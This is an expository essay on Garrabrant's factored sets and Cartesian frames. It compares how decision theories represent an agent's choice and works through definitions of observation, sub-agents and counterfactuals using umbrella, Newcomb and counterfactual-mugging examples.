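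To answer a question about some of the observations, one reads every piece whose scope includes at least one of them. The amount of information read is the total entropy of those pieces, not counting information that pieces with wider scopes already supply. This amount is never less than the entropy of the observations in question. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible question.

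Suppose two sensors detect only the symbol's number and two others detect only its colour. Storing the number under the first pair and the colour under the second is a perfect condensation. With the original probabilities, answering a question about one colour sensor requires 0.88 bits, the entropy of the colour. A modeller who uses grue in place of colour needs both grue and number to reconstruct that sensor's reading, so the same question requires 1.85 bits.

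The comparison still works when all the probabilities are 0.5, a case in which the factored-set method finds no model. Colour then needs one bit and grue needs two. Colour needs fewer bits only because two of the sensors respond to it. If they responded to grue instead, grue would need one bit fewer than colour.

Both theories therefore start from a list of variables, as Pearl's method does. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on how to divide what they see into separate observations. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes both theories as arguing from agreement on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, to agreement on many abstract concepts. Assuming agreement on a few variables is weaker than assuming a full list of causal variables, and people who share instruments can often meet this assumption. But Garrabrant wanted a reasoner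 to be able to question assumptions of this kind.

In practice, the choice of observations matters a great deal. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) scored features taken from small language models, using each word's position in a short passage as an observation. On the openings of children's stories, where phrases such as "once upon a time" fall in the same positions, the best features reduced the cost of questions. On random passages from the web, no method did appreciably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner points out that this shows only that shared concepts in ordinary text do not line up with word positions, not that they are absent. Using grammatical units as observations might have given a different result.

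Eisenstat's central theorem is that two modellers with perfect condensations of the same observations agree on the combined information filed under any given scope and all wider ones, even if they divide it up differently. Kirchner did not test whether two good condensations of real data agree in this way.

Perfect condensations are rare, and the approximate results are weaker. *Research directions in condensation*, a research agenda from 2026, describes conditions under which the pieces of two nearly perfect condensations correspond one to one, but the pieces must have clearly different scopes. A random walk, in which a quantity moves up or down at random at each step, does not meet that requirement. If two people each summarize a long walk by recording its position at a few times, and they choose different times, no entry in one record matches an entry in the other, though a few entries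 from one are enough to estimate any entry in the other fairly well.

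## An agent's choice as one partition among others

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is the partition into {0,1} and {2,3}, with one part for each option. Garrabrant models choices this way in the closing discussion of his paper on temporal inference. Nothing in a factored set marks this partition as a choice rather than another kind of fact, such as the forecast or whether the agent leaves with nothing. Most formal decision theories do separate choices from other facts, though they disagree about what a choice is.

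### Acts, decision nodes and propositions

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the classic treatment of expected utility, Leonard Savage defined an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. Breaking it into the bowl is the function that gives a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. The states don't include what the cook does, so the cook assigns probabilities to states but not to acts.

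Savage's axioms also require the cook to have preferences among all functions from states to outcomes, including many that nobody could carry out. The cook has three real options (the bowl, a saucer or the bin), with six possible outcomes between them. With two states, there are 6² = 36 functions, and one of them gives a six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten.

Influence diagrams are causal graphs with extra kinds of node. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), squares stand for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a square is an information link, and the agent can base that decision only on nodes linked to it in this way. An ordinary node comes with probabilities conditional on its direct causes, but a decision node has none until someone specifies the agent's policy.

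This makes Newcomb's problem awkward to draw. The predictor presumably relies on some feature of the agent's character that also leads to the choice. But an arrow from that feature to the decision square would mean that the agent observes the feature and can choose any response to it.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) treats acts as propositions, like everything else the agent has beliefs about. Garrabrant and colleagues quote its definition of an act as "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". If propositions are sets of worlds (Jeffrey's theory also allows algebras with no smallest events), one-boxing is the set {0,1}. The agent assigns a probability to one-boxing, just as it would to rain.

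| Framework | What one-boxing is | What marks it as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Savage | A function: $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, $0 if it is empty | It is an act, and acts are not events |
| Influence diagram | One value of a node | The node is a square |
| Jeffrey | The set of worlds {0,1} | The agent can make it true |
| Factored set | One part of the partition {0,1}, {2,3} | Nothing |

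Jeffrey's decision theory treats a choice as an ordinary fact with a probability. If an agent is sure to take the $10, every other choice has probability zero, and conditioning on one of them gives 0/0. Savage's theory avoids this problem because it does not assign probabilities to acts. Factored sets go further than Jeffrey in treating choices as ordinary facts, because they also drop his condition that an act must be something the agent has the power to make true.

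### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's earlier framework kept choices separate. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that gives one world for each pair. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has an example with an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent the set if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls the set if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, since choosing the top row ensures {ur, us} and choosing the bottom row prevents it. The agent does not control whether it rains.

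The elements of A are not necessarily physical actions. If the agent sees the weather before deciding, the frame has four rows: always carry an umbrella, never carry one, carry one only if it rains, and carry one only if it is sunny. One can treat the first two as the simple options and the last two as policies built from them, or the other way round, and Garrabrant deliberately favours neither description.

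Another column can represent a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Every row then has the same world, m, in that column. Any set the agent can ensure must contain m, and any set it can prevent must exclude m, so the agent no longer controls anything, including its umbrella. To recover the earlier result, the modeller has to assume there is no meteor. This is a serious limitation of the definition for an embedded agent, whose existence depends on the rest of the world.

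Cartesian frames don't start from a given list of variables. The *Introduction* objects that traditional models assume one way of carving the world into variables and don't allow switching to another. The set of worlds in a frame has no built-in structure, and a modeller can define many frames on the same set.

But the theory's list of basic notions still begins with the agent's ability to "freely choose" between options. Rohin Shah concluded in the *Alignment Newsletter* that frames cannot apply directly to deterministic physical laws and that they describe what agency looks like from the inside.

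If the predictor is perfect, this assumption gives the agent control of the forecast. Only worlds 0 and 3 of Newcomb's problem exist in that case. If each row settles how many boxes the agent takes, every entry in one row is world 0 and every entry in the other is world 3. The columns are identical, so there is effectively only one, and the agent's choice of row determines the forecast. This result follows from treating the choice as free in a set that has no worlds where choice and forecast differ, without any argument that the choice influences the forecast.

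### From free choice to independent factors

Garrabrant told AXRP that he was unsatisfied when he finished this work, because the function from A × E to worlds seemed to be made of simpler things that the theory didn't describe. He could explain a function as a relation in which every input goes with exactly one output, but he had no similar explanation of the product A × E. Writing the inputs as pairs implies that one could change the agent's half without changing the environment's half. He wanted to know what turns a plain set of inputs into a set of pairs.

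That question led to factorizations. Garrabrant writes in the paper on temporal inference that a factored set model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

In an example from Shah's summary, Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and the only two outcomes are that someone presses it or nobody does. In Alice's frame, her options are the rows and Bob's are the columns, and three of the four cells hold the outcome "pressed". The factored set model has four underlying worlds, one for each cell, with Alice's choice and Bob's choice as its factors. A function maps three of these worlds to "pressed" and the other to "not pressed". Bob's frame would give the same model.

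The missing label mattered little mathematically even in the earlier theory, where transposing the table swaps agent and environment. Shah deliberately uses an unnatural example in which the atmosphere is the agent and "chooses" whether to trap sunlight. The two theories differ slightly when an agent has only one option. A frame allows this, but a factor must have at least two parts, so such an agent does not appear in the factored set.

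Garrabrant replaces the assumption that an agent chooses freely with the weaker assumption that certain partitions can vary separately. This explains the independence in free choice, but it applies equally to two coins, which vary independently without choosing anything.

A modeller can still make the agent's choice free by choosing a suitable factorization. In two of the four factorizations of Newcomb's problem, the choice is a factor, so only constants come strictly before it and nothing else in the model helps to determine it. If the factors are the forecast and its accuracy, however, the choice depends on both. A frame whose rows are the agent's options cannot represent this dependence, because nothing in the environment affects which row the agent picks. Treating the choice as one partition among others therefore allows, but does not require, a model in which other facts determine it.

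### Information as partitions, decisions as coordinates

A model can represent information by partitions without treating choices as partitions. The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed such a model in 1971 for systems whose decision-makers each know different things. A world in his model, which he called a point of the hybrid space, lists a state of nature and one action for each agent. In *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021), Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier revived the model to describe games.

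In the simplest example, Alice plays top or bottom, Bob plays left or right, and there are no random events, so there are four worlds: TL, TR, BL and BR. An event is a set of worlds, and an agent's information is the collection of events it can observe before acting. This collection is a field, meaning that it contains the complement of each member and the union of any two. When the number of worlds is finite, a field corresponds to a partition, because its smallest non-empty events don't overlap and together include every world. If Alice sees Bob's move, her information is the partition {TL, BL}, {TR, BR}. If Bob sees nothing, his information is the partition with a single part, {TL, TR, BL, BR}.

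A strategy is a function from worlds to an agent's actions that gives the same action for all worlds in the same part of the agent's information partition. The order of play follows from the information. For example, if Alice's information depends on Bob's move but not the reverse, Bob moves first. A conventional game tree fixes the order first and adds the information afterwards. Witsenhausen's approach and Garrabrant's both derive an order instead of assuming one.

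But some patterns of information have no consistent order. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the other's move. Alice could play top exactly when Bob plays left, and Bob could play left exactly when Alice plays bottom. No world fits both strategies. Witsenhausen's solvability condition excludes such cases by requiring exactly one world for each state of nature and each combination of strategies. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025), a recent application, also requires that no agent's information depend on its own decision.

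Any partition of the worlds can be somebody's information, as long as these conditions hold. For example, a third agent might learn only whether the play was in {TL, BR} or in {TR, BL}. But a decision has to be one of the coordinates, so this partition cannot be anyone's decision unless the modeller adds a coordinate for it. In a factored set, the same partition can serve as a choice without changing the model. The reasons for representing information as partitions therefore do not by themselves support treating choices as partitions.

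*Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021), by the same three authors, uses the model to treat choices and other events alike in a different way. Each node of one of Pearl's graphs corresponds to one of Witsenhausen's agents, so a patient's recovery is formally a decision, based on whether the patient took the drug and on some noise. An intervention changes the information that a node's decision can depend on. The test for independence, which is close to Garrabrant's, divides the known variables suitably between the two sides and checks whether the two sides' sets of ancestors overlap. *Universal Decision Models* (2021) generalizes the idea by giving a decision space to agents, causal variables, points in time and economic entities.

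In these models, every variable is formally a choice, so no choice is special. This applies only to the variables listed in the model. The average temperature of two rooms has no decision space until someone adds a node for it, whereas in a factored set the average is already a partition.

### Agents that move between variables

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), Martin Biehl argued independently, from research on artificial life, that a fixed set of variables is too restrictive to define an agent. He works with simple universes such as the Game of Life, where a random variable is the state of one cell at one time. The perception-action loop, the common model of an agent, represents the agent as a fixed sequence of random variables.

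Biehl's test is that a definition must not rule out anything that known agents do, just as a definition that makes everything blue fails if there is a green agent. He applies the test to lifelike patterns such as the glider, five live cells that travel diagonally across the grid. These patterns have three features that a definition must allow:

- compositionality: a pattern can extend over several cells and several moments;
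- degree-of-freedom traversal: it can occupy different cells at different times;
- counterfactual variation: if the universe starts differently, it can occupy other cells or fail to appear.

The decisive feature seems to be variation between possible histories. A list of variables can include different cells at different times, but the list is the same in every history. In some histories those cells will contain the glider, and in others they will be empty because the glider is somewhere else.

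Biehl replaces variables with patterns rather than partitions. A pattern fixes the values of particular cells at particular times, and it corresponds to an event, the set of histories in which it occurs. He proposes that a pattern is an entity if each part of it makes the other parts more probable. He grants that this isn't enough to make it an agent, because soap bubbles also meet this condition.

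His argument therefore supports Garrabrant's objection to fixed lists but not Garrabrant's proposed replacement for them. Partitions can meet the criteria, with some care. "Which quarter of the grid is the glider in at step 100?" is a partition of the possible histories if one of the answers is "there is no glider". Similarly, if an agent might not exist, the partition for its choice needs a part for the worlds where it doesn't exist, and that part isn't one of the agent's options.

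The alternative is to add worlds that no observer could tell apart. The umbrella frame with a meteor has two rows and three columns, which make six pairs but only five distinct worlds. As a factored set it would have six underlying worlds, including two with a meteor that differ only in whether the agent would have carried an umbrella if it had been born. Every part of the choice partition is then an option again, but the model contains facts about what an agent that never existed would have chosen.

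### Starting from actions

*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) makes actions more basic than causes instead of giving them equal status. It begins with a circularity in the usual account of interventions. An intervention on X should affect other variables only through X. To check that an action meets this condition, an experimenter must already know what X causes, but interventions were supposed to explain what "causes" means. The problem is mild for a machine whose wiring an engineer can inspect, but much worse for gross national product, because it is unclear which policies directly affect GNP and nothing else.

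Another of their examples is the division of a person's day into work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must add up to 24 hours, so someone who exercises more has to do less of something else. Whether a change counts as an intervention on exercise or on work seems to depend on what the person intended, and people do not always know their own motives. Similarly, with factored sets, no factorization of the possible days has both work and exercise as factors, because nobody can do 20 hours of each on the same day.

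Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism of only one variable. The direction of the arrows between variables therefore depends on which actions count as elementary. They call this approach phenomenological causality and intend it for domains where nobody can trace a physical link from cause to effect.

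*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to show what can go wrong when people haven't agreed which actions count as interventions on which variables. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, and A becomes 1. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well. If she accepts an action as an intervention on B only when the results match her model, no experiment can prove her wrong.

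Jørgensen and colleagues list four desirable properties for a rule that matches actions to interventions, and prove that any rule with all four is circular. Under a circular rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment. An experimenter who wants to test causal models must therefore give up one of the properties and restrict which actions count as which interventions.

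Garrabrant's method of inference avoids this circularity because it uses patterns of independence rather than experiments. But an agent that wants to act on the results still needs a way to link its actions to the factors. If an action changes two factors at once, the agent cannot tell from the factored set whether the factorization is wrong or the action was two changes made together.

An embedded agent cannot easily supply this link by listing its actions at the outset. In the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, each action has its own probability distribution over what the experimenter observes, so actions are outside the worlds, like Savage's acts, rather than events within them. This suits an experimenter in a laboratory, but an embedded agent has no well-defined output channel from which to read off a list of actions.

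### The case for and against equal status

One argument for equal status comes from physics. Biehl points out that if the laws of nature are the same everywhere, they are the same in regions with and without humans. They do not mark any variable as a choice. Demski and Garrabrant likewise want an embedded agent to reason about itself "as just another physical system". This shows that choices aren't among the basic facts, but marking them could still improve a world model. Temperature isn't in the basic laws either, and a model of a heating system would be worse without it.

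A better argument is that the boundary between agent and environment can be redrawn. A sports team can be the agent, with the other team and the pitch as its environment, or one player can be the agent, with the teammates as part of the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a corporation, whose departments and employees are agents at lower levels. An influence diagram marks one set of decisions, so each change of viewpoint needs a new diagram, whereas one model based on partitions can represent all the viewpoints. In the button example, Alice's choice and Bob's choice are two partitions of the same four worlds, and the team's choice is their common refinement. The worlds of Newcomb's problem can also be used to model the predictor as an agent, since the predictor's choice is the forecast.

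The main argument against equal status is that a decision theory has to know what is up to the agent. Jeffrey's formula gives an expected payoff for each part of any partition, whether or not the parts are options. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100 whichever it takes:

| Partition | Expected payoff for each part |
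|---|---|
| Choice | One box: $990,000; both boxes: $11,000 |
| Forecast | One-boxing: $1,000,010; two-boxing: $990 |
| Accuracy | Right: $500,500; wrong: $500,500 |

A forecast of one-boxing has the highest figure. A theory that only selected the best part of any partition would therefore pick out boxes whose contents reflect such a forecast, which the agent cannot bring about by choice. This mistake is impossible in Savage's theory, because it ranks only acts and the forecast is a state.

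A world model can reasonably represent all partitions in the same way when the modeller is outside the world. The modeller already has to supply the payoffs, and could also specify which partition is the agent's choice when it is time to decide. Only the decision theory would then distinguish that partition from the others. An embedded agent, however, has to find its own choice among the partitions.

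The factorization does not identify the agent's choice. If the factors are the choice and the forecast, each has two parts, and swapping the two factors leaves the structure unchanged. If the factors are the forecast and its accuracy, the choice is not a factor. A rule that an agent's options must be a factor would therefore count the forecast as a choice in both cases and miss the agent's actual choice in the second.

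Daniel Filan made a similar point on AXRP, saying that not all partitions should count as agents and asking what restriction might identify those that do. Garrabrant agreed that one could add a restriction but saw no good reason to. He wanted definitions that don't require deciding what counts as an agent, and his definitions of observation and sub-agents apply to any partition. This makes them more general, but an agent cannot use them to identify which partition is its own choice.

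In the same interview, Garrabrant said that he felt "a little more confused" about how to define agents than he had before he developed factored sets. His usual definition was that "agency is time travel", meaning that the future affects the past because an agent models the future and acts on the model. Factored sets were partly an attempt to understand real time, in which nothing travels backwards, so the definition made less sense to him.

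Garrabrant suggested, as a possible repair, that an agent might be something for which two orders in time disagree. Someone drives to the shop because they are going to eat, so the meal comes first in the agent's reasoning, although the drive comes first in physical time. Factored sets could supply more than one order, because conditioning on an event changes the histories of partitions and so can change which partition comes before another. He called this "a vague hope" and did not turn it into a definition.

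## Observation, sub-agents and counterfactuals defined for any partition

Garrabrant has no settled definition of an agent, but he still defines what it means to observe something, to belong to a larger agent and to act differently. These definitions refer only to partitions, and none of the partitions has to be somebody's choice.

One small example, adapted from Garrabrant's own example of an agent watching a coin, is enough to test all three. An agent goes out with or without an umbrella. The factors are the weather, what the agent does if it rains and what it does if it is dry. Each has two parts, so there are eight worlds:

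| World | Weather | Plan for rain | Plan for dry weather | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | rain | carry | carry | rain, umbrella |
| w2 | rain | carry | leave | rain, umbrella |
| w3 | rain | leave | carry | rain, no umbrella |
| w4 | rain | leave | leave | rain, no umbrella |
| w5 | dry | carry | carry | dry, umbrella |
| w6 | dry | carry | leave | dry, no umbrella |
| w7 | dry | leave | carry | dry, umbrella |
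| w8 | dry | leave | leave | dry, no umbrella |

The last column is the outcome partition W, which records everything the agent cares about. It puts w1 and w2 in the same part because, on a rainy day, the agent does not care what it would have done in dry weather. The two plans together are the agent's policy, a partition with four parts. The act itself, whether the agent carries an umbrella, is a different partition, with parts {w1, w2, w5, w7} and {w3, w4, w6, w8}.

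### Observing rain

According to Garrabrant, a partition A observes an event E relative to W if two conditions hold:

1. A is orthogonal to the partition {E, not E};
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E does not occur.

Under this definition, whoever chooses A can safely assume E, because the choice does not affect whether E occurs and makes no difference to W if E does not occur. The definition does not imply that E occurs.

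The plan for rain observes the event of rain. The history of this plan contains only the plan itself, and the history of the weather contains only the weather, so the first condition holds. On dry days (worlds w5 to w8), the outcome depends only on the plan for dry weather, so the plan for rain is not in the outcome's history and the second condition holds too.

A short calculation shows why the assumption is safe. Suppose the agent's payoff depends only on W. The expected payoff of an option a is then

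P(E) × (expected payoff of a if E) + P(not E) × (expected payoff of a if not E)

P(E) is the same for every option by the first condition, and the expected payoff if E does not occur is the same for every option by the second. The options therefore differ only in their expected payoffs if E occurs, so an agent that considers only the cases where E occurs will rank them correctly.

The whole policy does not observe the event of rain, because its plan for dry weather affects the outcome on dry days. Garrabrant therefore gives a second definition, for observing a partition X. A must be orthogonal to X and must be the common refinement of several partitions, one for each part of X. Each of these partitions must be orthogonal to W given that its part of X does not occur.

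The policy meets this definition when X is the weather. It is orthogonal to the weather and is the common refinement of the plan for rain and the plan for dry weather. Neither plan makes a difference in the weather the other is for. Garrabrant describes the agent as dividing into sub-agents, each of which observes a different part.

An agent that has to decide whether to carry the umbrella before it knows the weather fails the test, as it should. Its choice has only two parts, "carry" and "leave", so the only coarser partition has a single part. If the choice is the common refinement of two partitions, at least one of them must therefore be the whole choice. But the whole choice affects the outcome in both kinds of weather, so it cannot be orthogonal to W given either kind.

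The bare act also fails when the agent knows the weather. The act's history includes the weather, because an agent with different plans for rain and dry weather decides whether to carry the umbrella based on the weather. To count as an observer, the agent must be modelled as choosing a policy. Decision theorists call this approach updateless because the agent evaluates whole policies in advance, including how they do in cases that its evidence later rules out.

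Neither condition refers to eyes, sensors or an input channel, which suits an embedded agent. But the conditions are so strict that an agent whose senses can fail, however rarely, observes only how things look. Suppose a fourth factor determines whether the agent misjudges the weather, and the agent has one plan for days that look wet and another for days that look dry. The plan for wet-looking days now affects the outcome on some dry days, so the agent no longer observes rain. It does observe the event that the day looks wet.

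Garrabrant suggests that some orthogonality is a simplifying assumption an agent makes in order to decide. An agent looking at a coin that came up heads might assume that its decision has no effect in worlds where the coin came up tails. He grants that this may be only approximately true, and says that an embedded agent has to work with approximations. He doesn't specify how large an error is acceptable.

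### Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

Two puzzles from decision theory each violate one of the conditions for observing an event. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Garrabrant takes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the agent can see into both boxes. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the problem, the million is in the second box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box upon seeing the million there.

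If the agent sees the million, taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000 and taking one would yield $1,000,000, so an agent that assumes the box is full will take both. But agents that plan to do this rarely see a full box. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and the agent takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, the plan to take one box when the second is full has an expected payoff of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for the plan to take both.

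The factors can be the plan for a full box, the plan for an empty box and whether the predictor is right. The contents of the box depend on the plan for a full box and on whether the predictor is right. The plan for a full box is therefore not orthogonal to whether the box is full, and the first condition fails. A different factorization would not help if the predictor is reliable, because the plan and the contents are then statistically dependent and cannot be orthogonal.

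The second condition still holds. If the box is empty, the payoff is $0 or $1,000, depending only on the plan for an empty box.

By the same definition, the plan for an empty box does observe that the box is empty, because it doesn't affect the contents and makes no difference when the box is full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) reaches a matching conclusion in its own terms. The prediction depends only on what the agent would do with two full boxes, so an agent that finds the second box empty can freely take the $1,000. The agent can therefore safely assume what it sees when the box is empty, but not when it is full.

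Vladimir Nesov posed the other puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. Nesov excludes the simpler reasons to pay. The agent learned of the game only after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying in advance. The offer will not recur, and the coin would have landed the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse, so the agent has no reason to pay to benefit its counterparts there.

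If the coin and the plan for tails are the factors, the plan is orthogonal to the coin, so the first condition holds. But if the coin lands heads, the plan for tails determines whether the agent receives $10,000, so the second condition fails and the agent does not observe tails.

| Choice | Event | Orthogonal to the event? | Orthogonal to W if the event does not occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for rain | Rain | yes | yes |
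| Plan for a full box | The box is full | no | yes |
| Plan for tails | The coin lands tails | yes | no |

Small changes to the umbrella example produce the same failures. The first condition would fail if someone seeded the clouds only when they expected the agent to carry an umbrella in the rain. The second would fail if someone paid the agent on dry days because it would carry an umbrella if it rained.

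The agent in each puzzle does see the box or the coin in the everyday sense of "observe", but Garrabrant's definition is about whether the agent may ignore the alternatives. Someone who refuses to pay Omega thinks that an agent may always ignore alternatives it knows to be false. The definition gives this person no reason to change their mind, because under it, whether ignoring alternatives is safe depends on the payoff of the whole policy, including the payoff if the coin lands heads. But it does identify where the two views can disagree, since evaluating policies in advance and updating on the evidence give the same ranking when both conditions hold, as with the plan for rain.

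### Sub-agents

Garrabrant described on AXRP how he would carry over the idea of a sub-agent from Cartesian frames to partitions. A partition C is a sub-agent of a partition D if C is orthogonal to the outcome W given D, so someone who knows D learns nothing more about W from C.

He illustrates this with a team that deals with the outside world through one official channel. D is what the team sends through the channel, and C is what one member decides. The members may argue on an internal platform, but if none of it gets out except through D, knowing their arguments adds no information about the outcome once D is known.

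Suppose two people set the plan for rain, and the plan is "carry" only if both vote for it. The two votes replace the plan for rain as factors. If the plan is "leave", the votes may have been yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Both votes are then in the history of the first person's vote, because knowing that the plan is "leave" makes them dependent. But the outcome depends only on the weather and the plan for dry weather, so the first vote is orthogonal to W given the plan. If the plan is "carry", both votes must have been yes, and the first vote is again orthogonal to W. The first voter is therefore a sub-agent of the pair.

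If the first voter could also leave a spare umbrella by the door after losing the vote, the outcome would depend on how that voter voted even once the plan was known, so the voter would no longer be a sub-agent of the pair.

Every coarse-graining of D is a sub-agent of D, because it is constant once D is known. In the original example, this makes each plan a sub-agent of the policy. Any two partitions are sub-agents of the partition formed by combining them. The original example also matches Garrabrant's translation of one kind of sub-agent from Cartesian frames, which uses one factor for the sub-agent and a pair of factors for the larger agent.

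Daniel Filan asked on AXRP how this relation could be symmetric. Orthogonality given D does not depend on the order of the two partitions, so C and W are interchangeable. If the first vote is a sub-agent of the plan relative to the outcome, then the outcome is also a sub-agent of the plan relative to the first vote. Filan found this strange because the weather and the umbrella are not members of the team.

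Garrabrant accepted the symmetry because he did not want to restrict which partitions count as agents. He acknowledged that the Cartesian frames version was not symmetric and that the translation may have lost something. The Cartesian frames version treats C as a sub-agent of D if every structure-preserving map from C to a particular frame passes through D. In that frame, the agent picks a world and the environment does nothing. The frame therefore plays a different role from C, and the two cannot change places.

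The symmetry is a smaller problem than how easily a partition qualifies as a sub-agent. A coin in another city has nothing to do with the umbrella, so it is orthogonal to the outcome given the policy and counts as a sub-agent of the policy. The definition excludes the weather, which still affects the outcome after the policy is known. It therefore identifies partitions that have no influence on the outcome except through D, but membership of a team also requires some influence through D.

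### Changing some factors and keeping the rest

The proof that every partition has a smallest history combined some factors of one world with the remaining factors of another. Garrabrant calls the function that does this the chimera function because it fuses properties of different worlds. Given a set C of factors and worlds s and t, it returns the world that matches s on the factors in C and t on all the others.

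We can use the function to answer some "what if?" questions. Suppose the actual world is w6, a dry day on which an agent that carries an umbrella only in the rain has left it at home. To find out what would have happened if it had rained, we take the weather from any rainy world and everything else from w6. This gives w2, in which the agent carries the umbrella. To find out what would have happened under the opposite policy, we take both plans from w3 or w7 and the weather from w6. This gives w7, a dry day on which the agent carries the umbrella.

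It is harder to say what would have happened if the agent had carried an umbrella. Changing the weather gives w2, and changing the plan for dry weather gives w5. The agent carries the umbrella in both worlds, and each differs from w6 in one factor. Most people would choose w5, since carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain, but specifying only that the agent carries an umbrella doesn't determine which world to choose.

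Garrabrant calls a partition counterfactable if it equals the common refinement of the factors in its history. The policy is counterfactable because its history consists of the two plans, and their common refinement is the policy. The bare act depends on all three factors, whose common refinement distinguishes all eight worlds, but the act has only two parts, so it is not counterfactable. Knowing whether the agent carries an umbrella does not determine the values of all three factors, which is why the question about w6 has several answers.

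Few partitions pass this test. A model with n factors has 2ⁿ counterfactable partitions, one for each set of factors. With three factors and eight worlds, only 8 of the 4,140 partitions are counterfactable, including the one-part partition.

Unlike an intervention in a causal graph, the chimera function cannot override the agent's plan and put an umbrella in its hand. It can only return one of the eight worlds, and in each of them the agent does what its plan specifies. It can therefore change the act only by changing something the act depends on.

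A weaker version of the definition takes into account what the agent cares about. A partition X is counterfactable relative to W if the common refinement of its history is orthogonal to W given X. Different ways of bringing about the same part of X may then lead to different worlds, but they do not lead to different outcomes.

The plan that two people set by voting is not counterfactable in the strict sense, because three different pairs of votes could result in "leave". But it is counterfactable relative to W, because given the plan, the votes have no further influence on the weather or the umbrella. In general, a choice is counterfactable relative to W exactly when everything in its history together forms one of its sub-agents.

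Carrying an umbrella does not by itself satisfy even this version, because the weather may still be wet or dry when the agent carries one, and W distinguishes the two cases.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

In a short 2022 essay, Garrabrant returned to the idea and applied it to single events. He presented the essay as speculative and warned that he would probably regret some of the definitions. An event E is counterfactable relative to W if every partition that comes before {E, not E} is orthogonal to W given E. To find out what would follow from E, the modeller replaces the factors in E's history with their values in some world where E occurs, and reads off the outcome. Garrabrant proves that the choice of world doesn't affect the outcome. If two such worlds gave different outcomes, some factor in E's history would still make a difference to W once E was given, which the definition rules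 out.

He thinks events that fail the test are described in too little detail. Asking what would happen if the agent carried an umbrella is like asking what would happen if it did either of two different things. The remedy is to replace E with a more detailed event that is counterfactable and comes no later than E. The added details should be ones that the description of E left out, not an arbitrary specification of the whole world.

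Evidential and causal decision theory can both be understood as ways of filling in the details. Suppose it rains with probability 0.3, and the agent plans to carry an umbrella with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it is dry. The weather, the plan for rain and the plan for dry weather are all independent. The agent carries an umbrella with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The evidential method picks one of the four worlds with an umbrella at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Rain then has probability 0.27/0.34, or about 79 per cent. The causal method replaces "the agent carries an umbrella" with "the agent would carry an umbrella whatever the weather", which fixes both plans and leaves the probability of rain at 30 per cent. Besides the factored set, the evidential method needs a probability distribution that gives every world a positive probability, and the causal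 method needs a causal graph from which the factored set was built.

The difference disappears if the options are policies. Fixing both plans to "carry" gives a 30 per cent chance of rain by either method, because the policy is independent of the weather. Garrabrant shows that the two theories recommend the same choice whenever both are defined and every option is counterfactable.

This does not settle Newcomb's problem, because the two sides can disagree about the factors. If the factors are the choice and the accuracy of the forecast, the choice is counterfactable, and changing it changes the forecast. Both theories then recommend one-boxing if the predictor is usually right. A causal decision theorist will reject those factors, since the agent cannot change a forecast that already exists. If the factors are the forecast and its accuracy, the choice depends on both and is not counterfactable,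 so the agent still has to decide whether to hold the forecast or its accuracy fixed. Garrabrant's result shifts the dispute from rules for choosing to which factorization is right and how to add the missing details.

Garrabrant thinks both theories fill in the details wrongly. In a prisoner's dilemma between two people with similar psychology, the players share some of the reasoning that leads to their choices, but not all of it. How far one choice carries over to the other depends on how their reasoning divides into shared and separate parts, and he expects the answer to lie between the two extremes. He thinks an agent would have to examine its own decision process to find the right details, but gives no procedure for this.

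A commenter on the essay doubted that real events could ever pass the test. Asking what would have happened if there had been a snowstorm in Vermont last night makes little sense if the previous day's weather has to stay the same. Nearly everything earlier on Earth could have influenced the event, so a counterfactable version of it might have to describe almost the whole state of the world. Another commenter thought the world is more modular and most things have little influence on one another.

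Garrabrant replied that histories are so large only for an updateless agent, whose task is computationally intractable anyway. Two prisoners could condition on everything that happened before they entered separate cells, which would leave much smaller histories. A coarse world model would shrink them too. He also suggested treating counterfactability as a matter of degree, so that adding details to an event brings it closer to meeting the definition. These are reasonable ways to make the idea practical, but conditioning on the past gives up the updateless viewpoint, which allowed the definition of observation to deal with counterfactual mugging.

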